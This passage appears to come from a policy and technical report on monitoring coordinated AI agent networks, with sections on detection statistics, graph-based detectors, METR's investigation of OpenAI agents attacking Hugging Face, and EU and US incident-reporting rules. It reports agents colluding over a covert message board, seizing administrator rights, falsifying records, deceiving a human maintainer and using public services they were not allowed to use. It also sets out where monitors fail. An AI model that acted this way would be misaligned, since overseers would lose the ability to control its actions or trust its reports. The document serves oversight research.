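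Statistical tests are meant to separate coordination from coincidence, but a mistake in the test can produce a misleading result. In the wiki data, Murtuza's program paired edits to the same page within 24 hours and counted the pairs by two different agents. It then shuffled the agents' names many times to see how often chance would produce as many. In the first attempt, all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents, and the result looked highly significant (p ≈ 0.0005). But the program had discarded every pair by a single agent before the test began, so no other result was possible.

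After correcting this and excluding the busiest general pages, Murtuza found that 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%) came from different agents. That was significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, because agents tended to edit the same page several times in a row. Yet the agents' messages to one another clearly show that they did coordinate. The first version of the test indicated coordination for the wrong reason, and the corrected version measured editing habits that had little to do with coordination.

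### How strong a signal has to be

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, asked when a hidden group is detectable at all. They studied 26 influence campaigns on social media whose accounts were already known. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, they calculated how likely such close timing would be if the two had acted independently. They turned this probability, p, into a score:

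Y = −ln p − 1

The average score is 0 for independent pairs and higher for coordinated ones. For a small group of k accounts among n, one practical method can detect the group's presence if the average score within it exceeds

√n / (k − 1)

Among 10,000 accounts, a campaign of 100 can be detected if its pairs have an average score of about 1.0, or a typical p of 0.13. That is a fairly weak signal for any one pair, but the group contains 4,950 pairs. A campaign of 20 has only 190 pairs, so it can be detected only if the average score is about 5.3, or a typical p of 0.002. This method can therefore find small groups only if they coordinate much more closely than large ones.

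Combining several kinds of evidence helped detect real campaigns much less than the theory predicts. In theory, if accounts coordinate equally strongly in M independent ways, such as hashtags, replies and re-shares, the required score falls by a factor of √M. With seven ways, the campaign of 20 would need a score of only 2.0. But in the real campaigns, pairs of accounts typically overlapped in only one or two of the seven kinds of action, and different parts of a campaign used different ones. By the theory's standard, every campaign that was easy to detect from the combined evidence was already easy to detect from a single kind of action.

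The search found dense clusters almost everywhere, even where the theory predicted that detection was impossible. In one version of the analysis, which allowed for each account's daily routine, the theory ruled out detection for 51 combinations of campaign and action. The search still found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but the group it returned contained significantly more campaign accounts than a random selection would in only 15. Iannucci and colleagues conclude that a dense cluster is not evidence of coordination, because ordinary users also form tight clusters. The study used ordinary social media accounts, and populations of near-identical agents would probably produce even more innocent clusters.

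### Detectors built for teams of agents

A company that runs its own agents can also see who sends messages to whom. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to find compromised agents. After each round of conversation, it converts every agent's messages into embeddings and adds the links between agents. A graph neural network, a model that combines information about each agent with information about its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. G-Safeguard stops other agents from receiving messages from those it flags.

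The researchers assigned some agents to spread false information, or gave them corrupted memories or tools, while the group answered questions. They trained the detector on groups of eight and tested it on larger ones. The table shows the share of agents that behaved incorrectly or maliciously after three rounds.

| Number of agents | Without G-Safeguard | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
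| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

These are large improvements, and a detector that still works with 80 agents after training on eight is useful. Results for other attacks were less consistent. When attackers used corrupted tools against agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of misbehaving agents was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts. When the agents formed a chain, for example, the share was 29% with G-Safeguard and 21% without it. The models the agents ran on are also old by 2026 standards.

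Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard can act only after some agents have been compromised. It also learned from examples with known attackers and clear correct answers. An ideology can't be checked against a set of correct answers, and the first agent to adopt it may not have been attacked. *GUARDIAN* (2025), another graph-based detector, tracks agents and removes anomalies as a conversation proceeds, which could help to locate the point where a new idea entered a group. But any detector that looks for unusual agents will have trouble if the whole population gradually moves in the same direction.

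### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1,000 campaign accounts are hidden among 1.5 million agents, about as many as Moltbook had registered by the end of January. A detector catches 95% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will correctly flag 950 accounts and wrongly flag 14,990 (1% of 1,499,000). Only 6% of its alerts will be right:

950 / (950 + 14,990) ≈ 0.06

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, checking all of them will take more than 2,600 hours. The detector has a low false alarm rate, but it still produces more false alerts than true ones because innocent accounts outnumber campaign accounts by about 1,500 to one.

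A second signal can change this dramatically if it is independent of the first. The monitor might flag only accounts that act in close synchrony and also repeat claims from a single hidden source. The table compares several invented cases:

| Rule for flagging an account | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 950 | 14,990 | 6% |
| Both signals, equally good and independent | 903 | 150 | 86% |
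| Both signals, but the second catches only 60% and wrongly flags 5% | 570 | 750 | 43% |
| Both signals, but half of the innocent accounts that set off the first also set off the second | 903 | 7,495 | 11% |

Even a mediocre second signal helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first signal's. In the last row, the second signal is as good as the first at catching campaign accounts, but the two produce many of the same errors. Synchronised timing and similar wording would probably share errors in this way on an agent platform, because a legitimate team with shared instructions and a shared schedule triggers both. Provenance or a record of who owns each account may add more than another measure of similarity.

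The choice of which accounts to monitor also affects the share of alerts that are correct. Jiang and colleagues counted only 12,684 Moltbook agents that had posted or created a community by the end of January. If all 1,000 campaign accounts were among them, the first signal alone would produce 950 true alerts and 117 false ones, so 89% of alerts would be correct.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 Moltbook agents for four signs that one operator might control several accounts: duplicate text, activity in the same ten-minute periods, numbered names and replies to their own posts. At least one sign applied to 3,734 agents (13.7%), but requiring three or more would reduce the number of suspects to 20. Without knowing who controlled the accounts, no one can say how many of the 3,734 were wrongly suspected, or how many groups run by one operator the stricter rule would miss.

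### Tracing voices back to their sources

A provenance record links each report to the information it was based on. If 500 agents say that human reviewers are deleting agents' work, a monitor can use the record to check whether 500 agents saw this happen or all repeated one post. This would help the monitor judge the claim and tell whether the grievance arose in many places or spread from one.

Boots recommends keeping three separate records: who communicated with whom, which report relied on which source, and who may approve which action. A citation records that an agent explicitly used a message, whereas receipt shows only that the message could have influenced it. Knowing where each report came from may be more useful to a monitor than to the agents themselves, since more of Boots's agents broke the rules when they could see this information.

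The main weakness of tracing claims to their source is that agents don't always cite what influenced them. An agent can read a claim, save it to memory in its own words and repeat it a week later as its own opinion. On an open forum, a monitor usually sees only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, which let METR trace how mailboxes spread. A claim that comes from a single source may also be true, so someone still has to check it.

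### Checking permission before an action

Monitoring beliefs becomes less urgent if an agent can't act on them without permission. In a permission check, software outside the agent compares each requested action with what the user has allowed, and blocks any that isn't allowed. The check is the same whether the agent is an extremist, has been tricked or is careless.

In Boots's networked study, a gateway outside the agents blocked every unapproved request, while reminding the agents to check their own permissions gave no demonstrated protection. But the setting was small and the experiment's designer had defined every permission in advance, so the result doesn't show that a company could write equally complete rules for agents with email, a web browser and a command line.

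The rules can cover only what someone has thought to restrict. OpenAI's agents were supposed to install software from the internal store where they built their message board, so a rule about who could use the store would not have stopped them. Posting on a forum is also usually an approved action, whether the post contains a recipe or a call for violence. And a check on an agent's own actions can't stop a person it has deceived into acting for it, like the maintainer whom the agent in the British government test pressed to approve its code.

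A list of blocked requests could also serve as a warning sign, but it could raise many false alarms, because agents sometimes overstep their permissions even when nobody has deceived them.

### Reading agent traffic at scale

All these methods produce cases that someone has to read. The Hugging Face investigation is the best available example of this work. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), as well as the message board entries. Over six days, the three investigators used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits were used to analyse the board. At the same rate, reviewing the 15,940 alerts in the base-rate example would cost almost $5 million, but the real cost would probably be lower because most forum agents leave much shorter records.

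The AI agents that did most of the reading often directed other agents. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check the work by hand but had to trust much of it. They found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time, and expect others remain. METR believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but no group of people could have read so much in the time available.

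Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader added a further risk, because it had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case of the model lying about what it had read, but isn't confident that it would have caught one. METR also worried that reading about agents colluding could make collusion more likely. The investigators had no access to the internal research model that most of the attacking agents ran on.

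Investigators could reduce this risk by giving a sample of transcripts to a model from another developer and comparing the results. They could also mix in transcripts whose contents they already know, to measure how often the AI readers miss something important. Human spot-checks alone give limited assurance. If people check 100 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Across 63,000 messages, that would mean about 1,900 wrong labels.

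The records may be incomplete or false. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received 1,196 that OpenAI had chosen because the agents had used the message board. The additional visits led METR to expand and revise its report substantially. To check how much of the board's activity the final collection covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity. But about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

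Simple data errors can be just as misleading. In Murtuza's wiki analysis, the program at first matched none of 5,217 recorded deletions to the pages concerned, because the page names were written differently in two files. Fixing this produced 3,969 matches. Agents using 53 names had restored pages that the wiki's moderator had deleted, but the early results showed no such restorations because of the naming mismatch and several other faults.

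## Who can see agent traffic, and who has to report incidents

METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because one company ran all the agents and agreed to hand over their transcripts. If several companies ran the agents in a network, investigators would need records from each one, and existing laws would rarely require the companies to report the incident.

### Who holds which records

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic receives every call an agent makes to a model on the developer's servers, so it can see the context and response of each call. The agent's operator, the person or company that runs it, holds its persona, memory and tools. A platform such as Moltbook can see accounts and posts, but not the reasoning behind them.

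In a hypothetical campaign that nobody ordered, an engineering firm's coding agent, running on developer A's model, complains on an agent forum that human reviewers keep deleting its work. A consultancy's research agent, running on developer B's model, saves the complaint to memory and posts a harsher version, claiming that agents will lose everything unless they lock the reviewers out. A third agent, running on an open model on a hobbyist's own computer, reads the second post, then emails the maintainers of a software library under three false names and asks them to let an automated account approve code.

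| View | What the campaign looks like |
|---|---|
| Developers | A sees a complaint. B sees its agent turn that complaint into a call for a lockout. Neither sees the third agent. |
| Operators | The hobbyist could find the false names. The two companies could find only their own agent's post and memory. |
| Platforms | The forum has two posts. The email provider has three messages from apparently unrelated people. |
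| The whole network | Nobody has this view. |

Developer B can best notice the belief hardening, because its agent's context contains the original complaint. But its monitoring may be designed to catch other problems. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The system checks whether the agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when the consequences are serious, for example when it moves sensitive data. A forum post might not count as serious, and if the consultancy had told its agent to join discussions, the post might even appear to follow those instructions.

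Developers could review everything that agents write, but they would then be reading a lot of their customers' private work. Some business customers' contracts prohibit the developer from storing that work at all.

Whoever holds the records may also fail to read them in time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. By contrast, the researchers who found the German wiki could read the agents' public messages but not their instructions.

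### What OpenAI has promised to disclose

When the wiki incident became public, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing.

OpenAI published its voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no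 fixed timetable. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face attack would have been handled as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the framework would have set no deadline for publishing the most serious incident the company has disclosed.

OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which models used a software repository as a message board. In another, agents were supposed to complete a workbook together using only local files. They had trouble sharing the files, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. The Indian Express dates a third case to October 2025, although OpenAI says it observed all six in the past six months.

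OpenAI's future reports will also cover coordination between models and attempts to evade oversight, even if researchers can't yet explain the behaviour, according to The AZB's *OpenAI to Regularly Report AI Misbehavior in New Transparency Push*. This scope is broader than most legal definitions of an incident. But OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, and it decides for itself whether to publish cases that might embarrass it.

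### An investigation on the company's terms

In late July, shortly before its staff went to OpenAI, METR proposed that developers log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those investigations would ask what motivated the agents, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The access that METR got was much narrower than what it had proposed:

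| METR's proposal | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for causes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

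OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster that ran the software store where they kept their message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so agents could have altered it before then. METR considers this unlikely, but it could not verify this because it had no transcripts from those days.

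Critics objected that a company under investigation should not choose the period and questions, or edit the result. Some pointed out that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to take part in the next investigation, and one argued that METR should have refused to continue without the transcripts from before the attack. METR addressed part of this in its report, acknowledging that it depends on good relationships with developers, that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It still stood by its claims and conclusions, and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked.

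This reply is candid, but it concedes much of the critics' point. Even if every statement in the report is correct, OpenAI excluded the question of what its training had done. Refusing, however, would have left the public with only OpenAI's own account. A legal right to investigate would ease this dilemma, because investigators wouldn't have to protect their relationship with the company to keep their access.

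### European rules on manipulation, incidents and forums

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so it could apply to a company whose agent deceived someone without being told to. The hobbyist in the invented campaign might be exempt, because the Act doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The ban also applies to one system at a time and protects people, not agents, so neither forum post would probably break it, even though the second post prompted the emails.

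Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties, which a voluntary code of practice sets out in detail. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on this risk. But the code requires incident reports only for certain kinds of serious harm, such as a death, a major cybersecurity breach or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report is due within two to 15 days of the developer learning that its model was involved. A developer might therefore have to assess the risk of a manipulation campaign but not have to report one that happened. The Next Web points out that the wiki incident doesn't fit the reporting categories cleanly.

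OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent external investigation. In a group of agents that no one directs, these duties would cover each developer only for its own model, and no developer would have to find out what the other agents were doing.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates forums, defines the users of a service as natural or legal persons. An agent isn't a natural or legal person, but its owner is, so a forum that admits only agents probably still falls under the Act if it serves owners in the EU. A forum could argue that no person provided a post that an agent decided to write, and the Act doesn't settle the point.

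Most of the relevant duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess their effects on elections and public debate, including the effects of automated accounts. Because the duty concerns the platform as a whole, it could cover a group of agents that nobody directs, provided the group forms on a platform as large as X. Moltbook is far too small to meet the threshold, even if every registered agent counted as a user.

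### American reporting duties

California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, normally within 15 days. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold. A forum where agents were coming to share a hostile ideology would be even less likely to meet it.

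New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter deadline. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one did. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a competent authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to the state office in charge, which may help with networks that no developer has noticed. But if New York interprets "critical" as narrowly as California did, the faster deadline would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack either.

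The New York law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. A common estimate of a model's training computation is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the radicalization experiment by Seckin and colleagues, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

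6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is less than 1% of the threshold, so if a thousand agents running on this model radicalized one another, no frontier developer would have a duty to report it.

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website when it was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must report incidents immediately and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. Several bipartisan bills would make incident reporting mandatory, but none has become law (Tam, *United States*).

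Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require large developers to report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and would override some state laws on the subject. The government could ask a judge to block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Persuasion isn't on that list, so an influence campaign would be grounds for blocking a model only if it led to one of those three.

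### Ways to connect the records

An agent identifier is a credential that an agent would present with every post or request, linking the agent to a responsible owner. A platform could then tell whether ten supporters of a proposal have ten owners or one. This would have helped the maintainer who faced the invented reviewers in the British government test. It would help less against the invented lockout campaign, because those agents have different owners. Seeing separate owners might even reassure a monitor, but investigators could use the identifiers to find out whom to ask for records.

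A permanent identifier would let websites track what an owner's agents read and buy, and infer the owner's health or politics from that. A registry could issue a different identifier for each site and reveal the owner only under a court order, but the registry would attract thieves, and Moltbook failed to protect even its agents' access tokens. Owners who run open models can also leave the identifier out. A platform could refuse agents without one, but agents would then pose as people, as the hobbyist's agent did, and the platform would have to start checking its human users' identities.

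Logged channels are easier to introduce because an operator can set them up for its own agents. Clark quotes the Google DeepMind team whose agents split over cheating as recommending channels that are "explicit, transparent, and auditable". OpenAI's workbook case gives this some support, since those agents turned to the public internet after failing to share files locally. But agents could use the official channel for routine messages and improvise a secret one for the rest. Developers could test this by giving agents the same impossible tasks with and without an official channel, and counting the secret channels that appear in each case.

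Logs also contain whatever private information the agents handled, and someone has to read them. No one read the DeepMind agents' complaints during the run, and METR's investigation showed that reading logs can take a lot of resources.

A shared incident database would let investigators compare cases from different companies. METR took a first step in May 2026 with a report covering 44 incidents from several developers. Investigators could identify a network only if the entries included details they could match across cases, such as account names, the sites agents used and distinctive phrases. Developers may hesitate to share these details because doing so could expose customers, help attackers or lead to lawsuits. Limiting the full database to investigators and publishing only a summary would reduce those risks.

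A database that only developers can add to would miss much of what happens with open models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. They point to a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running locally, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. No developer's server would hold a record of such a worm, so its victims would have to make the first reports.

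Schroeder and colleagues went further in the 2025 preprint of their paper on AI swarms, proposing an "AI Influence Observatory" backed by the United Nations. The observatory could come closest to providing the missing view of the whole network if platforms gave it data on accounts and posts. But it would also need to pool information about people's political speech, and governments would disagree about which campaigns it should call manipulation. Independent research groups that share methods and findings but keep their data separate might be safer than one central archive, though slower to spot a campaign that crosses platforms.

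EU law gives approved researchers access to some data from very large platforms, but not from a small agent forum or a private mailbox. In the invented campaign, the observatory would therefore depend on the library's maintainers to report the three emails. If the observatory also collected public forum posts, it could notice that the emails repeated the call for a lockout, and then ask the forum and the email provider for records that might link the emails to the posts.
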